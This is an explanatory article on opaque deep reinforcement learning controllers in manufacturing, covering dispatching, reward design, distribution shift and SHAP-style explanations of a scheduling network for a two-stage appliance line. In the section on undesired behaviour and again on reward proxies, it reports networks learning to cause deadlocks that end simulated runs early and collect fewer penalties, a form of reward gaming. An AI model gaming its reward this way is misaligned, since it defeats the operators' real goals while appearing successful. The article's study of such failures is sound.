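# Opaque deep learning in production control: foreseeing and limiting undesired behaviour

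## Production control and the neural networks used in it

Production control consists of the short-term decisions that run a plant: when an order enters the shop floor, which waiting job a machine takes next, which of several machines gets a job, and what temperature, pressure or speed a process runs at. For decades, people, simple rules and conventional controllers have made these decisions. Researchers and some manufacturers now train neural networks to make them, mostly by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error in a simulated plant. These networks often outperform the older methods in simulation, but they are opaque. An engineer can inspect every number in one and still not know what it will do in conditions unlike those it was trained on. A wrong decision can stop a line, spoil a batch or damage a machine.

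### What a plant has to decide

Kuhnle, Kaiser and colleagues (2020), in *Designing an adaptive production control system using reinforcement learning*, describe a planning phase that produces a schedule for the next weeks or months, setting out what to make, how much of it, and by when. Production control begins when the plant releases the scheduled orders and work starts. The schedule is based on forecasts and the capacity that planners expect to have, so control has to deal with problems such as machine breakdowns and material that does not arrive.

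Mayerhoff and Schmidt, in *Reinforcement learning for autonomous production planning and control* (2026), reviewed 196 studies of learned planning and control, none of which reports a network in sustained autonomous control of a live plant. They distinguish several control tasks. Order release determines when an order may enter the plant, and therefore how much unfinished work is on the floor. Capacity control covers short-term adjustments such as overtime or a change of machine speed. Dispatching is the choice of the next job, and often of the machine for it, when a machine becomes free. A dispatcher reacts to the current queue without projecting a future sequence, unlike a scheduler, which draws up a timetable in advance. The tasks are linked, since releasing too many orders leaves dispatchers with long queues. Of the 178 control applications in the review, 158 concern dispatching, 13 order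 release and seven capacity control.

Plants with a furnace or a chemical reactor also have to choose process settings. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes two layers of such decisions. The lower layer holds a temperature or concentration at its target by changing, for example, the flow of coolant. The upper layer adjusts the target as demand or electricity prices change. The settings are usually continuous values, and the controller revises them at regular intervals instead of waiting for a machine to become free.

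The older tools depend on the decision being made. To choose jobs, plants mostly use dispatching rules, such as taking the job that has waited longest, the one due soonest, or the one that needs the least setup. Kuhnle and colleagues call such rules standard practice, especially in chipmaking, because they are simple and fast, though someone who knows the plant has to pick them and they do not adapt. Mathematical optimisation searches for the best schedule under constraints that someone has written out. *A Production Scheduling Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Real-World Constraints* (Hoss, Schelling and Klarmann, 2025) explains that in the classical job shop, where every job visits a set of machines in its own fixed order, the effort of finding the best schedule grows exponentially with the number of jobs and machines. For process settings, plants usually use feedback control.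 A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) corrects a setting according to the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error changes. Model predictive control uses an explicit model of the process to work out the best next moves.

Neural networks do not easily outperform any of these methods. Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, used data from a real chip plant with more than 1,000 machines. A solver that needed a few hours there would produce an outdated schedule, because conditions on the floor change within minutes. But the plant's experts had tuned its dispatching rules for each group of machines, and the learned policy improved on those rules by at most 4% in lateness and 1% in throughput. On simpler public test models, the same method cut lateness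 by double-digit percentages. Results from simplified models therefore somewhat overstate the networks' advantage in real plants.

### How a network learns to control a plant

Reinforcement learning describes control in four terms. The *state* is what the controller can observe about the plant at a given moment, as a list of numbers. An *action* is one of the choices open to it. The *reward* is a number that scores the step. The *policy* is the rule that turns the state into an action, and in deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. Training searches for network weights that make the expected total reward as large as possible, with later rewards discounted:

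R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 0, the more short-sighted the policy becomes. When γ is close to 1, a delay next week counts almost as much as one now.

For dispatching, the network typically gives each available job a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, use a standard formula for this in a simulated chip plant. If z(s, a) is the score of job a in state s, the policy picks that job with probability

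π(a | s) = exp(z(s, a)/η) / Σ_b exp(z(s, b)/η),

where the sum runs over all the jobs b on offer. A small η makes the policy take the top-scoring job nearly every time. A larger η makes it try others, which it has to do during training, since it can only discover that a job was the better choice by choosing it.

Training happens in a simulator because it takes so much trial and error. Kuhnle and colleagues point out that in a real plant, the network could learn no faster than production runs, and its early mistakes would reduce output. A discrete-event simulator jumps from one event to the next, such as a job finishing or a machine failing, so it gets through weeks of production quickly. At each decision, the network receives the state and picks an action, and the simulator returns the next state and a reward. After a batch of these steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly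 so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Mayerhoff and Schmidt found most often, also limits how much one update can change the policy. Once trained, the network takes little computation to run and picks actions fast enough for decisions on the shop floor.

It is hard to work out which actions led to a good result. In a chip plant, a wafer passes through hundreds of steps, and Yeganeh and colleagues note that the effect on the whole system shows only over thousands of actions. They therefore combine a delayed reward, based on throughput and machine use, with an immediate reward for each decision, based on processing time, idle time and violations of a corrosion limit. This technique, called reward shaping, makes learning feasible, but it also means that the network learns from proxies for the plant's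 production goals.

*Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems by which component controls the final schedule. In some, the network only suggests a starting point, which a conventional solver can overwrite. In others, the network fixes part of the schedule and the solver fills in the rest, or the network produces the whole schedule. When the solver can overwrite an odd suggestion, the suggestion may only waste computing time. Opacity becomes a serious problem for a plant when no later component can replace the network's choice.

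### The appliance line

A production line at the German appliance maker Miele is a good worked example because several papers describe the line and the reward and training of its scheduling network in detail. Müller, Grumbach and Kattenstroth (2024) trained the original network in *Reinforcement Learning for Two-Stage Permutation Flow Shop Scheduling*. Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) later described the problem again in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* to explain the network's choices.

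The line has two stages. A single pre-assembly station makes semi-finished products of eight types, in lots of 50 of one type, and each finished lot goes into a buffer with limited room. Four final-assembly stations draw from that buffer. Each works through its own fixed list of products, one at a time, and is idle whenever the buffer lacks the type it needs next. The setup effort for switching pre-assembly from one type to another depends on which type follows which. The only decision is the order in which pre-assembly makes the lots.

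That decision has two aims, in strict order of priority. The first is to never let final assembly stand idle. The second is to choose, among the sequences that achieve this, the one with the least setup effort. The aims conflict because long runs of one type reduce the number of setups but let the stock of the other seven types run down.

Exact optimisation is infeasible. In *Smaller Batches, Bigger Gains?*, a follow-up on lot sizes, Müller, Grumbach and Sabatelli (2024) estimate that a working week has about 300 lots, with three to five types to choose from at an average step. Even with three options per step, there are 3³⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 144 digits.

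Before each lot the network receives a state of a little over thirty numbers:

- for each type, the demand over the next 24 hours, less what the buffer already holds;
- for each type, the remaining demand up to the end of the planning period, again less the buffer stock;
- for each type, how long the stock in the buffer will last if pre-assembly makes no more of it;
- how full the buffer is;
- which type pre-assembly made last.

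The policy chooses among eight actions, one per type, and each action makes a lot of 50 of that type. An action mask removes the types that nobody needs again before the period ends, so the policy cannot choose them. The state does not include machine condition, and the simulator treats every processing time as fixed.

Idle time, the thing the plant most wants to avoid, does not appear in the reward at all. A bad choice leads to idle time only after a delay, so the designers used an earlier warning sign, which they call criticality: the demand for a type over the next 24 hours divided by the time its stock will last. If final assembly needs 200 more units of a type and the stock lasts four hours, the criticality is 50; with stock for eight hours it is 25. The reward for a step is

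r = r_crit + r_mgn − αq.

The first term penalises criticality, and the second adds a penalty when any needed type has less than 30 minutes of stock left. The last term is the setup effort q of changing type, multiplied by a weight α. This formula also lacks the strict ranking of the two aims. In a weighted sum, enough saved setup effort can outweigh some extra risk of idle time, so the ranking depends on a good choice of α and on the order in which the network learns.

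That order is a curriculum of three tasks. In the first, the network may choose only among the three most urgent types. In the second, it may choose any type still in demand. The third adds the setup penalty. The network moves to the next task once idle time averages below 100 seconds per simulated run over the last 100 runs. In the follow-up study, all ten training attempts with lots of 50 succeeded, after roughly 800,000 decisions on average. The network that Fischer and colleagues examined was trained on weeks drawn at random from a set of six with different demand and buffer sizes, to make its policy less dependent on any one week.

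In the original study, the trained network clearly outperformed a genetic algorithm, a conventional search method that combines good schedules to produce better ones. The network's task is somewhere between dispatching and scheduling. It picks one lot at a time, as a dispatcher would, but it does so in the simulator, and its choices together form a plan. In the lot-size study, Müller and colleagues had each network produce 20 plans and kept the best. A person could review such a plan before the line runs it, which is harder when a network picks the next job for a machine that has just become idle.

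### Opaque models, readable policies and explanations

The appliance network is small by current standards, and its inputs and outputs all mean something to a planner, but it is still opaque. A model is opaque, or a black box, if people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell from its parameters why it makes the decisions it does. This is true even if the plant owns the file with the weights, because each weight contributes to many decisions and none corresponds to a rule such as "never let type 3 run out".

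A readable policy is simple enough for a person to follow step by step. Fischer and colleagues give small decision trees as the usual example. The appliance line could use a very short tree: if any type has less than 30 minutes of stock, make the type that will run out first; otherwise, make another lot of the type made last. This is probably a poor policy, since it might keep making the same type until the buffer is full. But a planner can see that flaw by reading the tree, without running a simulation.

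Post-hoc explanation keeps the opaque network as the controller and uses a separate method, after training, to explain its decisions. The explanation often consists of attributions, which are numbers for how much each input contributed to one decision. An attribution might show that the network chose type 3 mainly because its stock was low. Fischer and colleagues applied two methods of this kind to the appliance network. Such an explanation can be wrong about how the network decides, a risk that a readable policy avoids because its rules can be read directly. An explanation of one decision also may not apply to the next. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) contains a similar observation about chemical plants, that the control action a learned policy computes now gives no information about its future decisions.

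### What counts as undesired behaviour

Undesired behaviour is any action or sequence of actions that the plant's operators would reject, whether or not anyone wrote a rule against it. The definition includes behaviour that breaks no written rule because operators leave a great deal unwritten.

The physical limits, at least, are written down. For example, a reactor must stay below a critical temperature, and a vessel below a certain pressure. A single bad setting can break such a limit, though the breach may come some time later.

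Deadlock is different because each step towards it can look harmless. On the appliance line, it happens when the buffer fills with types that no final-assembly station needs next. Pre-assembly then has nowhere to put the missing type, final assembly cannot start without it, and the line stops. When Müller and colleagues cut the lot size to 10, networks learned to cause deadlocks. A deadlock ended the simulated run early, and a shorter run collected fewer penalties.

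A plant can also keep running while neglecting one product type. If a policy always finds something more rewarding to make, that type runs out, and a final-assembly station on the appliance line eventually has to wait for it. Rare orders face a similar risk, such as the few urgent "hot lots" with tight deadlines in chip plants, which a policy that does well on average may still handle badly. Measuring only total lateness can hide this, because ten orders that are each one hour late add up to the same total as one order that is ten hours late, although the customer with the ten-hour delay will notice the difference. Hoss and colleagues include maximum lateness and the weighted number of late jobs among the objectives in their simulator, and either would distinguish the two cases.

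Worn equipment and scrap are the easiest harms to overlook, because a schedule can look excellent while causing both. A policy that always prefers the fastest machine may wear it out early, and one that keeps changing a valve setting can wear out the valve. Scrap often results from poor timing. Wafers can corrode in the chip plant that Yeganeh and colleagues describe, so the designers added a corrosion penalty to the reward and a separate filter that removes infeasible choices before the plant carries them out. Few designers address such harms this thoroughly. Mayerhoff and Schmidt found that time-based aims, such as total production time and lateness, dominate the rewards in the literature, while cost and risk appear mostly as secondary terms. Training a network on time alone rewards it for protecting machines or wafers only when doing so also saves time.

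## Why undesired behaviour is hard to foresee

Plant operators cannot tell in advance what a learned policy will do, and the obvious reason is that the policy is opaque. But much of the difficulty comes from how reactive control works, how training scores a policy and how plants change, and would remain even if the whole policy could be printed on one page. Explaining the network or replacing it with a simpler policy can therefore help only with the part that opacity causes.

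### No rule to read and too many states to try

An engineer can easily find out what the appliance network does in any one state by entering the thirty-odd numbers and seeing which product type it returns. Establishing something about all states is much harder, for example that the network never starts another lot of type 1 while type 3 is about to run out. Nobody can derive such a statement by reading the weights, so the natural alternative is to try every state.

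A rough count shows how far that gets. Suppose an engineer divides the buffer stock of each of the eight types into ten levels. That gives 10⁸ combinations, and because the network also receives the type that pre-assembly made last, there are eight times as many states:

10⁸ × 8 = 8 × 10⁸.

At 1,000 checks a second, the job takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, which would be acceptable for a plant. But the network also receives the demand for each type, and ten levels of demand for each of eight types multiply the number of states by another 10⁸, to 8 × 10¹⁶. The check then takes about 2.5 million years. Even this count leaves out the demand up to the end of the planning period, and it treats all values between two levels as the same state, although the network's choice may change between them. For comparison, Fischer and colleagues analysed a record of 103 decisions.

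The count includes many combinations that cannot occur. For example, the buffer has no room for full stocks of all eight types. But which of the remaining states occur depends partly on what the policy does, so an engineer cannot rule them out without running it. Some verification tools check whole ranges of inputs at once instead of each state separately, but someone must first define what counts as a wrong choice. Checking single states also finds only choices that are wrong in themselves, so it would miss a deadlock that builds up over twenty harmless-looking lots.

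A readable policy must handle the same 8 × 10¹⁶ states, but the short decision tree for the appliance line, with its 30-minute rule, covers them all with two branches, and a planner can consider each branch in turn. This difficulty therefore comes from opacity, though readable rules can also produce undesired behaviour that their readers miss.

### No schedule to inspect beforehand

When a solver produces a timetable, a supervisor can check it before the shift and notice that an urgent order sits idle until Thursday. A dispatching policy provides no complete schedule to check in advance, because it makes one choice at a time, and each choice depends on which jobs have arrived by then and which machines are still running.

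That leaves two ways of judging the policy: run it in a simulator first, or look at what it did in the plant afterwards. A simulated run does yield a schedule, but only for one particular sequence of arrivals and breakdowns. If a machine fails ten minutes later than it did in the simulation, a different job may be first in the queue when it restarts, and everything downstream can change from there. (The simulator may also be wrong about the plant, which is a separate problem.)

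The usual measures of schedule reliability do not help much either, because they require a plan and a purely reactive policy does not produce one. Engineers often compare planned completion times with actual ones, or count how many jobs had to move after a disruption.

The appliance network is a partial exception, because a planner can read its weekly plan in advance. But if a station breaks down, the plan no longer matches the line, and the planner has to use the network to generate a new one.

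Opacity has little to do with these difficulties. Even a very readable rule, such as "earliest due date first", produces no timetable in advance. However, people can work through a readable rule on paper for an imagined shift and see which information cannot affect its choices. For example, a due-date rule will not change its choice because a queue at the other end of the plant has grown. If that queue is among a network's inputs, nobody can rule out such a change without testing.

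### Good averages and bad days

Since there is no plan to inspect, engineers rely on statistics from many simulated runs, and studies of learned schedulers mostly report averages. Training also maximises an average, the *expected* total reward. A policy can therefore score very well on both averages and still perform badly on the days that matter most to the plant.

An example from Pinedo, with invented figures, shows how this happens. One machine has to process three jobs, each taking four hours. Jobs 1, 2 and 3 are due at hours 5, 9 and 18. The penalty for each hour late is 1 for job 1 and 3 for each of the other two. A stoppage may delay the machine's start.

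| Order of jobs | Cost with no stoppage | Cost after a ten-hour stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | 0 | 48 |
| 2-3-1 | 7 | 32 |

The order 1-2-3 finishes every job on time if there is no stoppage or a stoppage of one hour. After a ten-hour stoppage, it is better to put job 1 last and limit the delay to the others. Suppose the long stoppage happens in one run out of 20. The average cost is then 2.4 for 1-2-3 and 8.25 for 2-3-1, so a policy trained on average cost would learn 1-2-3, which is the right choice by that measure. Long stoppages would have to occur in about 30% of runs before 2-3-1 had the lower average cost. But in a run with a long stoppage, the cost of 1-2-3 is 20 times its average, and a plant whose main customer would not forgive such a delay might willingly accept a cost of 7 on an ordinary day to avoid it.

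Another statistic, the conditional value at risk, shows this. It is the average over the worst few per cent of runs. For the worst 5%, it is 48 for 1-2-3 and 32 for 2-3-1, so the ranking reverses. Liu and colleagues mention scheduling studies that report such measures. They add that the results hold for the probability distributions each study specified, and give little information about changes that nobody modelled.

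Published results can also vary widely between runs. In 2020, Luo trained a network to choose among six dispatching rules as new jobs came in. In many of the test scenarios, it did better on average than each of the rules. But its results often deviated by more than 100%, clearly more than those of fixed rules or even random schedules, and a plant manager could not see this from the averages alone.

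None of this depends on opacity, because the simple textbook rule "earliest due date first" also produces the order 1-2-3 and does equally badly that day. Opacity makes it harder to predict which days will be bad. Anyone can see that a due-date rule ignores what a delay costs, whereas finding a network's weak spot takes testing.

### The reward is a stand-in for what the plant wants

The averages above at least measured the right thing, the cost of delay, but the reward often measures something else. On the appliance line, it penalises criticality (a type's unmet demand over the next 24 hours, divided by the time its stock will last) instead of idle time. Fischer and colleagues report that this was much more effective in training. The two measures usually agree, since types with high demand and little stock are the ones about to cause idle time.

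However, they can diverge. In a hypothetical case, final assembly uses 50 units an hour of a common type, and the stock will last two hours. It also needs a rare type, whose stock will last 75 minutes. After that, the plant needs only ten more units of the rare type that day. Each lot takes half an hour to make, and no other type matters for now. Pre-assembly will make two lots of the common type and one of the rare type. If the penalty adds up the criticality of both types after each lot, the two extreme orders compare as follows.

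| Order | After lot 1 | After lot 2 | After lot 3 | Total penalty | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare type first | 750 | 550 | 430 | 1,730 | none |
| Rare type last | 443 | 390 | 430 | 1,263 | 15 minutes |

If the rare type comes last, its stock runs out halfway through the third lot, and a final-assembly station waits for 15 minutes. This barely changes the score because the missing quantity is so small, while the ample stock of the common type improves it by hundreds of points. The order that causes idle time therefore scores better by 467 points. The designers' additional penalty for stock below 30 minutes would apply once here, and would reverse the ranking only if it exceeded 467 points. Whether the network learns the right order therefore depends on a weight that someone chose by trial and error.

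The real line's simulator also provides evidence of such a mismatch. In the lot-size study, Müller and colleagues compared plans that all had zero idle time, so the plant's own ranking favours the plan with the least setup effort. Setup effort averaged 191 for plans with lots of 20 and 228 for plans with lots of 50. But the reward ranked lots of 50 higher, with a total of −319 against −362 for lots of 20, after an adjustment that makes the two comparable. The plans that were better by the plant's ranking tended to run with lower stocks, which the reward penalised.

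The deadlocks in the same study show that a good score can hide undesired behaviour. When Müller and colleagues introduced a penalty for setups, the total reward of the networks with lots of 10 and 20 fell and then recovered. The network with lots of 20 had learned to save setups, while the one with lots of 10 had learned to cause deadlocks. Judged by reward alone, both training runs would have looked successful. The researchers then tried two gentler training sequences, one that raised the setup penalty in steps of 20% and one that started with lots of 20 and shrank them two units at a time. The policies still drifted permanently from the intended behaviour in nine out of ten runs with the first sequence and four out of ten with the second, even though the problem was known, the network was small and the designers were looking for undesired behaviour.

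Designers try to close such gaps in advance. For the public test models of chip plants, Stöckermann and colleagues based the penalty on the lateness of finished wafers, and multiplied it by at least ten if throughput fell or unfinished wafers ran later than under the existing rules. Otherwise, the policy might have made some wafers more punctual while making everything else worse. This formula did not give satisfactory results on data from the real plant, so they replaced it with a smoother one that multiplies lateness by the square of the throughput ratio. Under the new formula, a policy can offset a 1% loss of throughput by cutting lateness by about 2%. The exponent sets this trade-off, whether or not the plant's managers would accept it.

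Training a small decision tree on the same reward would create the same incentives, so making the policy readable does not remove this cause. The reward is the most transparent part of the system, a line or two of arithmetic, but its consequences only appear once an optimiser has searched for ways to score well. Opacity prevents engineers from spotting the result in the finished policy. In a tree, they could see a branch that fills the buffer with unwanted types.

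### One choice changes every later state

A controller's mistake changes its later inputs, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph still gets the same next photograph. If a policy leaves a machine idle at the wrong moment, the queue grows, and the policy has to make its later decisions with a longer queue.

*Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (2023) illustrates the mechanism with two queues and one server, which must choose a queue to serve at each step. Picking an empty queue wastes a turn while the other queue grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the server could finish 100 jobs a day and 90 arrive. A policy that wastes 5% of its turns keeps up, but one that wastes 15% finishes only 85 jobs, so the backlog grows by five a day without limit. A network following the second policy soon faces queues far longer than those it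 was trained on, and its choices there may be even worse, which lengthens the queues further. The paper describes a network that has learned from queues of about ten jobs and must then generalise to queues of 10,000.

A controller's decisions affect the backlog it has to handle later, even when the controller is a transparent rule such as "serve the longer queue". But the rule makes the same comparison with 10,000 jobs waiting as with ten, so its choice is predictable. A network trained only on much shorter queues has to extrapolate to 10,000 jobs, and no one can tell from its weights what it will do.

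*QGym* (2024) compares controllers on a set of simulated queueing systems. The standard learning algorithm PPO failed to keep the queues stable in every setting when the researchers used it without modification. It did better after first imitating a stable policy, but still fell short of the traditional methods. Training became fully stable only when the researchers built in a guarantee that a server never stands idle while there is work it could do. The learned policies then outperformed the traditional ones in most cases. A plant would notice these failures before installing anything, because they occurred during training, but they show that a flexible network can fail to learn a rule that is obvious to any foreman.

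Queues also react strongly to small changes in load. Cao, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *DynaSchedBench*, measure congestion at the busiest group of machines with a formula based on queueing theory:

C = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + (c_a² + c_p²)/2).

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use, and the two c² terms measure how irregular the arrivals and the processing times are. The first factor is 4 when machines are busy 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. If a plant trains its policy at 80% and then wins a large order that takes it to 95%, the load rises by less than a fifth, but congestion almost quintuples, so the policy is now running in conditions very different from those it was trained on.

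### How learned schedulers do in unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those that arise in use. In factories, new products, changed order volumes, worn machines and breakdowns nobody has seen before constantly cause it. Several recent studies measure its effects, almost all in simulation.

Stöckermann and colleagues ran the test closest to a real plant, using a simulated chip plant. They trained a policy for two areas of the plant on two scenarios, each with its own mix and volume of products and two random patterns of breakdowns. They also tested it on other scenarios. The policy kept some of its advantage over the plant's existing rules, but it did slightly worse than those rules on lateness in at least one scenario, and on throughput in at least one. The gains on this data were small to begin with, so a small drop in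 performance was enough to erase them. On a public model of a chip plant, a policy trained on 50 simulated days still beat the reference rules over six months, but by a smaller margin. It generalised poorly when it controlled only one type of tool. Stöckermann and colleagues suspect that more varied training would help.

*Harmonizing Real-Time Constraints and Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) simulates an abrupt loss of capacity at a critical workstation. The learned policy in the comparison recovered slowly and its results varied widely, which the paper attributes to poor generalisation to states outside its training. But a fixed heuristic did worst, with a total production time of 35.0, against 29.6 for a system that wrote itself a new priority rule once it detected the drop in throughput. This result counts against the idea that only opaque policies suffer when conditions change, but it comes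 from a single simulated failure and doesn't show how often such failures happen.

Changes in the size of the shop have given better results. In *BOLT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on batches of ten prefabricated building modules, which a few heavy vehicles carry between stations. Without retraining, they applied it to five batches of 50 or 80 modules, and it beat the best pair of dispatching rules on four of them. With 80 modules, its average production time was 13% shorter than theirs when there were three vehicles, but 1.5% longer when there was only one. An engineer who had seen the 13% improvement would hardly have predicted the small loss. The model also assumes that all processing and travel times are known.

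*RESCHED* (2026) also reports that policies trained on shops with 10 jobs and 5 machines, or 20 jobs and 10 machines, carry over to larger ones. *Dual Representation Enhanced Diffusion Policy for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) notes that learned policies often perform worse on unfamiliar problems, then presents one that achieves the best results of any learned method on most public benchmarks, including tests on new sizes and distributions. These are advances, but a plant cannot judge from a ranking of networks whether the best one will beat its current rules in a bad week.

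*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) compares a learned policy with twelve dispatching rules in shops where jobs arrive at random and machines fail. The policy beat all twelve rules at six of eight shop sizes. At the other two, with 50 jobs on 15 machines and 100 jobs on 20, at least one simple rule did better, by 1.5% and 0.5% respectively. So the failures in this literature are mostly modest losses of performance, and nothing in it suggests that learned schedulers collapse as soon as something changes. But performance measured by average production time would not reveal a neglected product type or a worn-out machine.

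Tests may overstate how well the networks perform. Cao and colleagues argue that training on fixed public problem sets leads networks to memorise the structure of those problems. Randomly generated problems avoid this, but their difficulty varies with the random seed, so a good result may only mean that the problems were easy. Some methods also leave out disturbances. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trains a scheduler from recorded solutions and reports good performance across several families of benchmarks, but its assumptions exclude random processing times, newly arriving jobs, breakdowns and cancellations. It also warns that performance beyond the tested distributions and sizes is not guaranteed.

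Liu and colleagues similarly conclude in their review that the evidence supports using these systems within declared operating conditions, but does not show that they are generally robust to new ones. They also distinguish between responding and adapting, which are easy to confuse. A fixed policy that makes a new decision whenever a job arrives is responding to a kind of event it was trained on. It does not adapt when the pattern of events changes unless somebody retrains it.

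A plant can record the range of loads and product mixes used in training, but because the network is opaque, the plant cannot tell from the weights how far beyond that range the policy still works. The network's output is not a reliable warning either. The probabilities it assigns to the possible jobs always add up to one, so the network picks a job in a state that was absent from training just as readily as in a familiar one, and it may assign that job a probability of 99%.

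## The case for explaining a trained network

Supporters of post-hoc explanation want to keep whichever network performs best and explain its decisions afterwards. Fischer and colleagues argue that deep reinforcement learning finds good schedules quickly, but that companies hesitate to adopt a controller whose reasoning they cannot see. Stobert, Lademann and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, argue that learned control is rare in real industrial energy systems for the same reason. Simpler models are easier to follow but often less accurate, whereas a post-hoc explanation leaves the network and its performance unchanged.

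An explanation lets an engineer check whether the network responds to the inputs that an expert would consider. If it doesn't, the reward, the state or the training may contain a mistake, which developers can then correct. Planners may also accept a schedule more readily if they get the reasons in terms they already use, such as stock and demand. Some choices that look like faults turn out to be sensible once somebody works out the reason for them.

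### Dividing the credit between inputs

Most of this work uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the network's output is the winnings. Let N be the set of all n inputs, and let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

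The first bracket is a weight, the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before input i. The second is the change in the output when i becomes known in addition to the inputs in S. So the Shapley value of i is the average change in the output when i becomes known, over all possible orderings.

Suppose a dispatching policy scores each waiting job from 0 to 100 using two inputs: whether the job is due today and whether the next machine on its route is idle. For one particular job, both are true.

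| What is known about the job | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| It is due today | 30 |
| Its next machine is idle | 20 |
| Both | 70 |

The due date adds 20 points if it becomes known first and 50 if it becomes known second. With two inputs, each order has a weight of ½:

φ_due = ½(30 − 10) + ½(70 − 20) = 35

φ_idle = ½(20 − 10) + ½(70 − 30) = 25

The two values add up to 60, the difference between 70 and 10. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this as one of four conditions that Shapley values meet. The other three are that two inputs with interchangeable effects receive equal credit, an input that never changes the output receives none, and the values for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate values. Shapley proved that no other formula meets all four.

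However, the result depends on what replaces an unknown input, because the network cannot run with an input missing. The software usually uses values from a set of background states and averages the outputs. If every job in that set were due today, the score with nothing known would already be 30, and the idle machine would get all of the remaining 40 points. Both answers are correct, but the earlier one explains why this job scores higher than a typical job, while this one explains why it scores higher than other urgent jobs.

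An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of inputs. The appliance network has 33 inputs, which makes 2³³ subsets, or about 8.6 billion, each averaged over many background states. Engineers therefore use approximations, mostly from a framework called SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). KernelSHAP runs the network on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the results, so it does not need the network's weights. DeepSHAP, which does use them, compares each neuron's activation in the actual state with its activation in a background state, then works back through the layers to divide the difference in output among the inputs. This is much faster, but for most networks it only approximates the Shapley values.

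### Slopes, trials and what-if questions

Input × Gradient is simpler still. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to an input, and the method multiplies it by the input's current value:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Input × Gradient needs no background states, but it can give a very different answer from the Shapley value. Suppose a policy's score for making a product is 100 − 40x, where x is the stock on a scale from 0 to 1. The average stock is 0.5 and the current stock is 0.1. Input × Gradient gives 0.1 × (−40) = −4. For a linear model with independent inputs, the Shapley value is the slope times the distance from the average, which here is −40 × (0.1 − 0.5) = +16. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses this formula in its comparison of methods. The score is 16 points higher than it would be with average stock, and 4 points lower than it would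 be with none. A planner who read the −4 as "low stock counts against making this product" would be wrong, because low stock raises the score relative to average stock. When the stock is zero, Input × Gradient gives it no credit.

The method also fails where the output is flat. When a network assigns 99.9% probability to one action, a small change in stock barely changes the output, so the slope is close to zero, even if a large change would reverse the decision.

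Gradient sensitivity ranks the inputs by how much a small change in each would move the output. The ranking helps find the sensors on which the policy depends most. Because the method averages the size of the slope over many states and ignores its sign, it doesn't give the direction of the effect or explain any single decision.

In a perturbation test, an engineer sets the inputs by hand and records what the policy does. For example, the engineer could lower the stock of type 3 in steps, hold everything else fixed and note when the network switches to making type 3. The test shows the network's behaviour directly, without dividing credit among the inputs, but it covers only the states that somebody thought to try.

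A counterfactual question is about what would have to change for the network to decide differently, such as how much more stock of type 3 there would have to be for it to choose type 5 instead. Fischer and colleagues note that the answers are easy for people to understand but can be hard to compute when there are many possible states.

Since these methods address different questions, they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). An engineer therefore has to decide which question they want answered before choosing a method.

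### Testing explanations of the appliance network

Fischer and colleagues complain that explanations of neural networks can rarely be refuted, because people look at a plot and then find a story that fits it. They therefore wrote down two hypotheses, both of which follow from the network's reward, before they computed any attributions for the appliance network. The criticality hypothesis was that low stock or high unmet demand for a type should count towards making that type and against making the others. The setup hypothesis was that having just made a type should count towards making it again.

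The test data came from 103 decisions in one simulated planning period. Type 5 dominated, with one unbroken run of 33 lots. Type 8 accounted for 13 lots, types 1 and 7 for fewer, and the network never selected types 2, 3, 4 or 6. Some switches were of the kind the designers wanted. At one point, the network changed from type 5, which had a criticality of zero, to type 8, which had a criticality of 1.10.

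The attribution software could not work with the original network, so the researchers copied its weights into a new one with the same structure. The copy's decisions differed from the original's in five of 103 cases, so the explanations describe a slightly different controller from the one that made the plan.

| Type | DeepSHAP | Input × Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supports both hypotheses | Supports both |
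| 5 | Supports both, with a few outliers | Supports both |
| 7 | Supports both in one direction only: ample stock, or having just made another type, counts against type 7 | Weak support for criticality, none for setup |
| 8 | Supports both, but few points show that having just made type 8 favours another lot | Some support for criticality, no clear support for setup |

The results are clearest for type 5, which had the most data. Input × Gradient assigned −0.17 to the stock of type 5, +0.12 to the stock of type 8, and +0.10 to having just made type 5. So ample stock of type 5 counted against making another lot of it, and ample stock of type 8 made it safe to keep making type 5.

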